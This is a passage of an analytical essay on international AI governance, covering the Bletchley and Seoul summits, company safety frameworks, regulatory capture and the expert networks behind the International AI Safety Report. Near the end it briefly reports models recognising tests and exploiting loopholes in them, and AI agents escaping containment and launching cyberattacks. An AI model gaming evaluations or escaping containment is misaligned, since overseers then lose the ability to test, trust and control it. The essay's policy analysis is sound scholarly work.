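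The signatories gave present harms and development more room than the British scope paper had. They wrote that human rights, fairness, bias and privacy needed attention and called these issues "critically important". They also mentioned the digital divide and welcomed policies that "could help developing countries strengthen AI capacity building". But they set specific agenda items only for frontier risk, on which governments were to build a shared scientific understanding and risk-based national policies. On development, they only welcomed possible action, without saying who would take it. They mentioned climate only as a problem that AI might help to solve, and did not mention the people who label training data.

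The *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that participants said developing countries may lack access to the technology needed to build AI, and that some called access to data and computing power one of the most critical needs. The summary also includes an £80 million programme for responsible AI in Africa, funded by Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others. That is a modest response to those needs, and Britain alone put £100 million into its new AI Safety Institute. The programme resembles the absorption of a demand, but the stricter test for absorption is unmet because the summary does not identify who raised the problem or exactly what they wanted, and there is no sign that they then went quiet.

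The people most afraid of AI also got little of what they wanted. *Taking control* (2023), a paper written before the summit, set out what would count as an "adequate" result. Governments would acknowledge that frontier AI might cause human extinction, and would agree in principle to limit further scaling and to require proof of safety before anyone developed or deployed very advanced systems. The Declaration refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but not to extinction, and it contains no limit on scaling. Some participants did suggest that companies should have to prove a model safe before release. The chair put that on a list of more ambitious policies for later meetings, and the companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. The summit therefore accepted a milder version of the warning without adopting the measures that would have burdened the companies most.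 A neo-Gramscian would expect this outcome, but effective corporate lobbying could also explain it.

### The critics' case

Sebastián Lehuedé, a researcher at Cambridge, attacked the summit's claim to be global in a commentary for the London School of Economics. Sunak had promised an international approach but invited only a few countries, so Lehuedé concluded that representation had never been a goal. He thought the focus on hypothetical disasters reflected the industry's interests and had little to offer countries where AI was already doing damage. In Cerrillos, a working-class district of Santiago, residents were fighting a planned Google data centre that would draw 169 litres of water a second during a severe drought. Workers in Kenya were labelling training data for less than $2 an hour. In Lehuedé's own research group, which brings together three Chilean universities, almost half of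 the researchers studied environmental questions and none studied rogue robots.

Chile and Kenya both signed the Declaration, which is a problem for Lehuedé's argument, but a smaller one than it seems. A minister's signature doesn't show that people in Cerrillos consented, and the text mentions neither their water nor the wages of Kenyan workers.

Writing for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions, Oliver Marsh argues in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks* that organisations concerned with catastrophe already had money, press attention and links to technology companies, so Britain should have acted as a counterweight instead of adding its own support. He accepts that studying new risks is reasonable, and that well-meaning technologists will naturally find the latest systems more interesting than duller harms. As evidence of unequal resources, he compares the €113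 million that technology companies spent on lobbying the EU in a year with the roughly €2 million that one philanthropic fund spends on advocacy for rights and democracy. The gap is real but is weak evidence for his point, because the larger figure covers lobbying for every purpose, much of it against regulation of any kind.

Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues come closest to the neo-Gramscian argument in *"Frontier AI," Power, and the Public Interest* (2024). Politicians had described a turning point for humanity and then produced voluntary commitments, non-binding codes and light-touch institutes. Leslie and colleagues think officials spent too much time on unforeseen capabilities and testing before release, and too little on who sets the agenda for frontier AI, who controls the means of producing it and who gains. They want AI to become a global public utility under democratic control. The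 Declaration does not say who should own or control frontier models, so their criticism is accurate on this point.

According to STAI CDT, a doctoral training centre, their article grew out of a discussion in the data ethics group at the Alan Turing Institute, which also hosted one of the four official events before the summit. Cox would expect giving critics a place in the process to soften their criticism, but here it evidently had not.

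### China, the South and the rival explanations

The organisers defended the summit's narrow scope by saying that other forums already covered the rest, naming the OECD, the Council of Europe, the G7's Hiroshima process and the Global Partnership on AI. CSIS lists nine countries at Bletchley that belonged to none of the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership: China, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. Bletchley was more open than the meetings it was supposed to complement, but British officials were also leaving the harms that critics cared about to bodies in which Kenya and Nigeria had no seat. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics reaches far more countries, though it isn't binding. The organisers' defence explains why a new summit should not repeat old work, but it does not show that southern governments would have divided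 the work in the same way.

China's presence is the hardest fact to reconcile with the idea of a northern bloc. Hawks in Sunak's own party opposed the invitation, but his team thought an agreement without China would mean much less. A realist would not have predicted the invitation, since the United States had been restricting China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. It is easier to explain if governments were responding to a shared danger.

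Chinese officials also had their own agenda. About two weeks before the summit, their government had launched its Global AI Governance Initiative, with broader themes and an appeal to developing countries. At the summit Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, insisted that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, a principle that also appears in *Ethics and Responsible AI Deployment* (2023). China signed the Declaration even though it does not include this principle. Since the text imposes no obligation, the signature could reflect real concern about the danger or a wish to be included in the discussions.

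The signatures of the other southern governments are just as hard to interpret. Lehuedé reports that 20 Latin American and Caribbean countries had agreed the week before to seek a common voice on AI governance, which suggests that some southern governments were making plans of their own.

Cuéllar writes that China, Brazil, India and Indonesia joined the agreement on testing models before release, but the chair's summary attributes it only to "a number of countries" and the companies. If the summary is more reliable, a wide group endorsed the principles while a smaller one made the practical arrangements, much as Cox would expect.

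The United States behaved more like a competitor of its host than the leader of a united bloc. President Biden issued an executive order on AI just before the summit, and his commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, used the event to announce an American safety institute. In a speech at the American embassy on the first day, Vice-President Kamala Harris asked whether losing a healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm is not "existential for him" when it happens to an older man. Harris was borrowing the critics' argument, which Cox's followers might call trasformismo. But Biden's order also dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers, so the argument had some backing in policy.

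The companies were divided as well. In the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs summaries* (2023), the chairs warn that nobody can withdraw an openly released model if it turns out to be dangerous. CSIS thought this scepticism about open release was aimed almost entirely at Meta, which gave its models away. Rules based on that scepticism would hurt Meta and help its rivals, which fits competitive lobbying better than a single hegemonic project.

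### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Many of the summit's critics rely on the empirical claim that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harms people already suffer. According to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, concerns about existential risk often eclipsed material harms in policy fights in 2023.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim on public opinion through three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risk. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated whether AI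 could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

The headlines about existential risk raised concern about it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study and scale | Change after existential-risk headlines | Adjusted p-value |
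|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they occur | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

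The adjusted p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. Only the fall of 0.42 in perceived impact suggests distraction. Its adjusted p-value is just above 0.05, and the fall did not recur in the larger third study. In every group of that study, people also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

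This is good evidence against a simple version of the claim, at least for Americans and Britons who answer right after reading a few headlines. Months of coverage might have a different effect, and nobody in Kenya or Chile took part. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) offer a philosophical critique of the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. In their reconstruction, such talk is supposed to distract by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy debates, helping companies steer discussion towards the future, and leading politicians to legislate for future AI. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk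 of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. They think that ChatGPT explains the investment better, and that executives owe their prominence to money and power they already had. On legislation, they point out that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, but concede that some trade-offs between kinds of risk may exist.

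Uuk, one of Swoboda's coauthors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk and was a guest at Bletchley. Most of their reasoning still holds up for American domestic politics, but it is weaker on the summit itself. They compare Bletchley with climate summits, which naturally put global warming ahead of habitat loss. But habitat loss has its own conferences and a treaty that nearly every state has joined, and there was no equivalent for the present harms of AI in 2023.

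### Public worry and government budgets

Neither work settles what happened to diplomatic attention, because a survey respondent can rate every danger nine out of ten, while a minister at a two-day summit has a fixed number of sessions. A finance ministry that pays for one institute also has less for another. Public concern about bias could therefore stay high while the officials who worked on bias moved to other jobs. Alarm about catastrophe could also increase work on bias, since an alarmed government may hire people who then work on every kind of harm.

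A proper test of the claim would compare budgets, staff and meeting time before and after 2023, in governments that took up frontier risk and in similar ones that did not. It would also examine whether the forums to which Britain referred the other harms received more money and made progress.

The evidence from Britain is mixed. *The Record* reported that, before the summit, the government dismissed an independent board of eight experts who had once been expected to hold public bodies to account for their use of algorithms. That looks like frontier risk crowding out work on present harms, though the dismissal could have had other causes. But ministers first announced the £100 million for a taskforce to promote AI adoption and build national capability, then turned the taskforce towards safety. Here frontier risk displaced industrial policy rather than work on present harms, which had never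 had the money.

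## The Seoul company commitments of 2024: do safety rules favour the leading firms?

At Bletchley Park, AI companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models, and at the second summit, in Seoul, they made promises about how they would run their own businesses. The British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024 that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The neo-Gramscian account predicts that such rules will favour the leading firms. Ordinary lobbying could also produce rules that favour them, so critics also need to show that a leading firm accepted a serious loss to keep the alliance credible.

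### Who signed, and what they promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text, lists signatories from six countries: nine American companies, two each from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and one each from Canada, China and France. Two American and two Chinese companies joined later. No Indian, African or Latin American company signed, and neither did DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, the Chinese companies behind many of the strongest models that anyone can download. But in December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made similar promises through a Chinese industry alliance.

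Each signatory promised to assess the severe risks of its frontier models before release and, where appropriate, during training. Each also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how it would stay below them, and publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The strongest promise was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold.

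Each company judges its own compliance. It sets the thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them, with advice from governments and outside evaluators only "as appropriate", and nobody can impose a penalty. Companies may also withhold commercially sensitive details from the public and share them with "trusted actors", such as the government of the country where they have their headquarters. OpenAI and Google might therefore tell the US government more about their models than they tell the public. The governments of Kenya and Brazil have no claim to this information, although their citizens use the same models. This is the clearest sign of hierarchy in the Commitments, but it places the United States above nearly every other country, including Britain, which co-hosted the summit but is not where OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has its headquarters.

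There were already reasons to doubt voluntary promises. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that four developers had agreed at Bletchley to give access for testing before release, but three of them had not given it to Britain's AI Safety Institute by late April 2024. The magazine asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory rules, and the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

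*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories had still not published a framework by November 2025. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models, identifies them in its list *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Country | Published a framework | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
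| China | None | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | Cohere | None |
| France | None | Mistral AI |

IBM and Samsung kept the promise only in part. IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Nine of the 11 American signatories kept the promise in full, but only three of the other nine did. A neo-Gramscian could reasonably say that the Commitments suited American firms best. But the companies that ignored them faced no penalty, so the Commitments did not hold those competitors back.

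Publishing a framework also demands little of a company. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria and gave them low marks. They found many commitments so vague that outsiders could not easily predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word, though they allow that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review for governments, cites a study of earlier voluntary promises, which found that companies had done best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

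Companies can also rewrite their frameworks, as long as they explain the changes publicly. Anthropic issued a new version of its framework in February 2026, and METR's *Published company policies* lists four further revisions since then. More importantly, *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) points out that Anthropic allowed itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them. The Seoul text contains no exception for what rivals do.

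### How a safety rule can protect incumbents

Safety rules can favour established firms by imposing compliance costs that do not vary with a firm's size, by setting standards that copy what the leading firms already do, and by requiring licences that limit who may enter the market. Critics often speak of "regulatory capture" without saying which of these they mean, and the evidence for each is different.

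To illustrate the cost argument, suppose that writing a framework, testing models and paying auditors costs every developer $10 million a year. The burden, measured as a share of revenue, shrinks as the company grows. The figures below are invented, except for the $500 million exemption threshold, which comes from American state law.

| Developer's yearly revenue | Burden if everyone must comply | Burden if firms under $500 million are exempt |
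|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | 0% |
| $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $20 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Without an exemption, the small developer pays 400 times as large a share of its revenue as the very large one. With the exemption, the small developer pays nothing, and the medium-sized developer becomes the most disadvantaged, paying more than 30 times the large one's share. A company also faces a sudden cost when its revenue passes $500 million.

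California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both reserve their heaviest duties, including publishing and following a safety framework, for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Legislators therefore protected the start-ups that warnings about regulatory capture are usually about. Companies just above that threshold have the most reason to complain, but even their compliance costs are probably small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars or more needed to train a frontier model. A company that can't raise that money can't compete at the frontier, whatever the rules on testing.

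There is better evidence that the leading firms supplied the standards. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. Ritchie and colleagues write that the Seoul promise to adopt frameworks drew inspiration from these three. Stelling and colleagues write that new laws increasingly build on the frameworks that came out of Seoul. In little more than two years, publishing a framework went from one company's own practice to an international pledge and then, in California, a legal duty. The firms that wrote the early frameworks had little to redesign when the law arrived.

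This sequence fits the neo-Gramscian account well, since the leading firms' practices became norms for others, but it is weaker evidence that competitors suffered. Legislators often start from existing practice because they have nothing else to study, and competitors can easily imitate a vague framework. The leading firms' advantage would be larger if lawmakers adopted detailed technical tests that suited one company's models and not another's.

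Licensing would be the most powerful of the three, because it could keep a competitor out altogether. The Seoul Commitments include no licensing requirement, so the evidence has to come from what company leaders have proposed elsewhere.

### What the leading firms have asked for

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable models and withdraw licences from developers that broke the rules. Critics have since cited this as the clearest case of an incumbent asking for a barrier to entry. Altman also said the rules should spare smaller companies and open-source projects below a capability threshold. He soon moved away from the proposal. In June 2023 Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI Act, and in 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval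 before releasing a model would be disastrous.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made a more detailed proposal in July 2026. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) described a body that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate a slowdown across the industry. The plan itself, from Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, follows the example of FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under federal supervision. It would work as follows:

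1. The body would choose benchmarks, and a model that passed certain scores would count as frontier-class.
2. Developers of such models would voluntarily submit them for review up to 30 days before release. The body would at first develop its tests in consultation with these developers and later write its own.
3. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

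The industry would probably provide most of the money. The plan therefore includes all three routes to incumbent advantage, though Hassabis also included protections against abuse. Models below the frontier would be exempt, and independent experts and open-source representatives would sit on the board. A new company could grow freely until its model matched the leaders'. It would then need approval from a body that the leaders had largely funded and whose first tests they had helped to design. But the leaders would face the tests first, and the body could delay their releases.

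Hassabis also presents the American body as a starting point for international standards, and hopes it would lead to a consensus under which everyone can benefit from AI. This sequence resembles Cox's account of how hegemony spreads from a leading state to international institutions. So far, though, this is one executive's proposal, and other governments have not consented to it.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took up the idea of a standards body together in September 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needed guardrails but objected to these labs writing them. Gomez has an obvious interest as a commercial rival, but he is hard to dismiss as an opponent of safety rules because Cohere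 signed the Seoul Commitments and published a framework. Cohere is also a leading Canadian company, and it was rejecting the bloc's leadership even though close allies such as Canada should be the first to accept it.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they turned to a body without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. A Chinese-language account by 李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes part of the resistance to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who had publicly opposed a new regulator. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry first. Their plan covers testing before release, reports of safety incidents and the certification of auditors.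 Some people in the industry feared it would become a barrier for developers of open models, although the planners did not expect to evaluate most of those developers at first.

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee at each company to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also said the firms would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

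Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies already took some of these steps or had promised them before. The accord is therefore another example of the leading firms' own practices becoming the standard. The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time", but earlier the same day Trump had promised that his government would not limit AI development or support calls for guardrails.

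### What company documents and capture research add

The language of the companies' own publications suggests the same conclusion. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) analysed 75 safety-related documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They took the top 25 search results for each company, removed irrelevant pages, and coded the texts' content and presentation. The companies described safety as a responsibility shared with users, governments and civil society, but were much less clear about who would answer for actual harm. They claimed authority from their technical expertise and presented safety as a continuing process that nobody could complete before release, which also left them room to fail.

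Anthropic wanted regulation to be as "surgical" as possible, and Google warned governments against hasty changes to liability. De and colleagues conclude that the companies invite outsiders to take part while keeping the power to set priorities. Their conclusion is close to Gramsci's account of leadership, though they use critical discourse analysis and take their idea of authority from the sociologist Max Weber.

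Some of the documents fit this interpretation less well. Anthropic said it wanted narrow rules because clumsy regulation would discredit the effort to prevent catastrophes. Google wrote that leaving the most contentious uses of AI to companies would be "undemocratic". De and colleagues treat such statements as part of how companies build authority. That may be right, but another reader could take them at face value. The study also covers only what three American firms published, so it can show how they wanted people to think about safety, but not whether legislators agreed or competitors lost business.

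Scholars of regulatory capture study industry's influence on government more directly. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for instance to keep out new competitors. In a 2024 paper on AI, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American policy. Fifteen of them mentioned agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, more than mentioned any other. They worried most that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that served some goals at the expense of others. The interviews are modest evidence that capture has happened, since they record what informed people believe. But they do show that many experts feared a different kind of capture from Stigler's, in which companies benefit from the absence of rules.

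### Companies against safety laws

The companies' lobbying is hard to reconcile with the idea that they want safety laws to shut out rivals. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed duties on developers of very expensive models. They should have welcomed the bill if it favoured them as much as the theory of capture by licensing suggests. Anthropic asked for changes and then wrote that the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The next year Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a lighter bill focused on transparency, and Newsom signed it.

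The companies' leaders and investors also took the dispute into elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million for candidates who favoured light regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supported candidates in favour of safety rules.

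Two of the firms closest to the summits, or their leaders, were thus paying for opposite campaigns. Industry leaders also disagreed outside elections. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development in September 2026, Altman and Hassabis expressed support, while Nvidia's Huang called predictions of disaster irresponsible and unscientific. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every developer, so a slowdown would hurt it badly. Huang's position therefore fits the rival explanation that each firm lobbies for its own interests. Anthropic's support for state laws is harder to explain this way because the laws bind Anthropic too, though a reputation for safety may be worth more to it than the cost of compliance.

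Government control has not reliably protected the leading firms either. In 2026, American officials restricted access to the Mythos models made by Anthropic, one of the companies that licensing is supposed to favour.

Chinese competition also limits how much any American rule could help an incumbent. The best models that anyone can download are now Chinese, and they are only some months behind the leading American ones. A licence requirement could keep them out of the American market, since Hassabis would apply his tests to models from every country, but a company in Nairobi or Jakarta could still download one. An American developer with heavy safety costs at home might even lose customers abroad to a Chinese competitor without them. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have a commercial reason to want international standards and to resist strict domestic ones until their competitors have to follow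 the same rules.

Mengesha offers a simpler explanation for much of this behaviour, one that does not require a hegemonic project. Caution benefits everyone but puts the company that slows down at a disadvantage, so each company waits for the others. Companies also resist fixed triggers for action because vagueness leaves them more bargaining power with regulators and competitors. On this account, a company could sincerely want a rule that bound the whole industry, refuse to adopt it alone, and oppose any version that seemed to favour a rival.

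### Are voluntary rules the prize?

Leading firms mostly resist binding rules, but critics argue that they build hegemony through voluntary ones. A company that publishes a safety framework, on this account, gains a reputation for responsibility, keeps control of the thresholds, and gives politicians a reason to delay binding rules. Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues made a similar complaint about Bletchley. The critics therefore see campaigning against SB 1047 and signing the Seoul Commitments as parts of the same strategy.

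The argument is coherent, but it changes what critics have to prove. Leading firms would be expected to push for strict laws if they wanted to shut out competitors, but to offer promises in place of laws if they wanted to avoid control. Critics who treat both a company's support for a law and its opposition to the same law as evidence of capture make their claim impossible to test. To support the argument about voluntary rules, they need cases in which a promise replaced a law that governments would otherwise have adopted.

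Seoul is not a good example of voluntary promises preventing regulation. Sunak had decided against rapid regulation before the companies signed anything. The Council of the European Union gave its final approval to the AI Act on 21 May 2024, the day the companies' promises became public. Legislators in California and New York later used the idea of a published framework in binding laws. The voluntary promises seem to have helped these legislators by giving them something to enforce, though the companies had designed it.

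The White House accord is much better evidence for the critics. Officials had drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but it stalled, and within weeks the president was praising "self-policing". The industry could not agree on a regulator but did agree on voluntary promises, and the signatories included Zuckerberg and Huang, who had opposed the regulator. According to Rugaber and colleagues, Alex Pascal, who directs a centre for internet research at Harvard, responded that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harms.

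But the order of events is also a problem for the neo-Gramscian account. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had done most to spread the language of frontier risk, asked for federal oversight and failed to get it. Meta and Nvidia, which were more sceptical of that language, got the outcome they preferred. If an alliance was using safety to lead the industry, its leaders lost an important argument to companies that wanted less emphasis on safety. A defender of the account could reply that the three companies wanted oversight on their own terms, funded by industry and based on tests they would help to write. That is true of Hassabis's plan, but the plan would still have given public authorities a power over the leading firms that the accord does not give them.

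Gramsci would probably place most of this conduct at the economic-corporate stage. The Seoul Commitments go somewhat further, because competing companies from several countries accepted a common vocabulary of thresholds and frameworks that lawmakers then adopted. But the companies have not made the sacrifice that leadership requires. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the White House meeting, and the delay may have been expensive, but this was the company's own decision about its own product. Anthropic's clause on rivals lets the company avoid sacrifice by relaxing its safeguards just when keeping them would hurt it most.

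## The International AI Safety Report and the safety institutes: experts as allies or as critics

The governments that met at Bletchley Park wanted a shared account of advanced AI's capabilities and dangers, and Britain, the host, asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI, to produce one. The first full *International AI Safety Report* appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Over the same period, government institutes that test AI models formed an international network. A neo-Gramscian would see the people who do this work as organic intellectuals, who present the priorities of the leading firms and states as neutral expertise. But they could also be an epistemic community, whose advice governments take because it seems sound.

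### How the report is made

Bengio makes the final decisions about the text. Under the UK government's rules for the first edition, an Expert Advisory Panel advises him, and the report must not recommend policies. The panel's members come from the countries Britain invited to Bletchley and from the UN, the EU and the OECD. The UK government expects them to promote the findings at home, which is close to Gramsci's idea of how intellectuals organise consent. The UK government says Britain provides the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a permanent international home.

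The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), had more than 30 writers. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A full draft then went to the panel, a group of senior researchers, 18 companies and about 30 civil society organisations, and the writers decided which comments to accept. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed it, but none of the writers lists a frontier developer as an employer. Two sceptics who often write together also took part, Arvind Narayanan as a senior adviser and Sayash Kapoor as one of the writers.

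The panel had nominees from 29 countries, about a third of them in the global South. The countries included China but not the United States. This is a strange membership for the expert body of an American-led alliance, although many of the writers still came from American universities and institutes.

Bengio and colleagues restricted the second edition to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. These risks include misuse, malfunctions (including loss of control), and wider effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions. The first edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the global divide in AI research, none of which has its own section in the second. A neo-Gramscian would care most about market concentration and the research divide, since they concern who owns AI and who gets to build it. In a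 foreword to the second edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called fair access to computing power and data essential.

The International AI Safety Report adopted the narrower scope because scientific understanding is thinnest at the frontier and other bodies can deal with the rest. It mentions the UN's new scientific panel, which Bengio also co-chairs (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). British officials gave a similar reason for the narrow agenda at Bletchley. That reason is more convincing here because the UN panel covers economic effects, the environment and human rights.

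Bengio and colleagues are somewhat critical of the companies. They write that developers have incentives to withhold important information, and that competition can push them to put speed before risk management. They also report that testing before release has become harder, because models more often recognise a test and exploit loopholes in it. They were cautious about loss of control, judging that the systems of late 2025 lacked the necessary capabilities, which suggests that they were not exaggerating the danger to flatter the firms. By September 2026, Bengio was describing AI agents that had escaped containment and launched cyberattacks (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

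### The network of institutes

The report's writers summarise existing research, while the institutes test models and develop testing methods. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the members of the institutes' network as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. AISI both coordinates this network and helps to run the report's secretariat.

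The network met in Seoul in July 2026, with companies and civil society groups present, and completed its first guidance document. The guidance, meant for outside evaluators, covers how to choose a benchmark, make results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities, and what logs to keep. AISI describes these evaluators as important for "trusted adoption of AI", so the institutes also hope their work will help AI spread.

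The guidance builds on a publication by NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute. Cox would expect the leading state's practices to become international norms in this way. But the guidance is mostly good laboratory practice, and a Kenyan evaluator who followed it would get more reliable results regardless of who wrote it. It would be stronger evidence of hegemony if it defined which harms deserve testing.

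### Money, careers, vocabulary and access

Bengio or a British evaluator could be sincere and still count as an organic intellectual, but only with ties to the leading firms and states. The obvious ties to look for are funding, careers that move between companies and government, a shared vocabulary, and access to models, which only the companies can grant.

The best-known account of the money is Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023). Open Philanthropy, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna largely fund, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which it had in effect created in 2022. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy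 also gave RAND, a large think tank, more than $15 million in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. It had given Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* adds that Good Ventures, another of the couple's organisations, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023.

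The same patron had ties to the companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and one of Open Philanthropy's senior officers sat on Anthropic's board. Moskovitz said any return on the investment would go back into philanthropy. Horizon's director denied that the programme pursued particular policies or selected fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk. But in a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had invited candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued ideological diversity.

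Fortune (2023) summarised the story as Open Philanthropy "covertly wielding influence across Washington". "Covertly" was too strong, since Horizon's website showed where some of the fellows worked. The money is good evidence that people worried about catastrophe had unusual access to lawmakers, but weaker evidence that they worked for the firms, because the firms were not paying them. They shared a patron with two of the firms, and that patron had worried about catastrophe before most of the companies were important.

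Licensing advanced AI, the policy the fellows and think tanks favoured most, also divided the companies, so if the experts were speaking for the firms, it is hard to say which one. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a researcher at RAND, circulated a licensing plan that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed licensing the next month. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it in June because it looked "like picking winners". Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher, feared that licences would entrench both companies.

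People who move between the institutions connect them more directly. Jason Matheny founded CSET, worked in the Biden White House, became head of RAND and in 2023 joined the trust that helps to choose Anthropic's board. One Senate fellow had come straight from OpenAI. In Britain, Ian Hogarth had invested in Anthropic before he took charge of the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute. Such moves give companies sympathetic listeners in government. They are also to be expected in a new field with few specialists. Horizon's director told Politico that government offices needed their own expert staff so that lobbyists would not overpower them.

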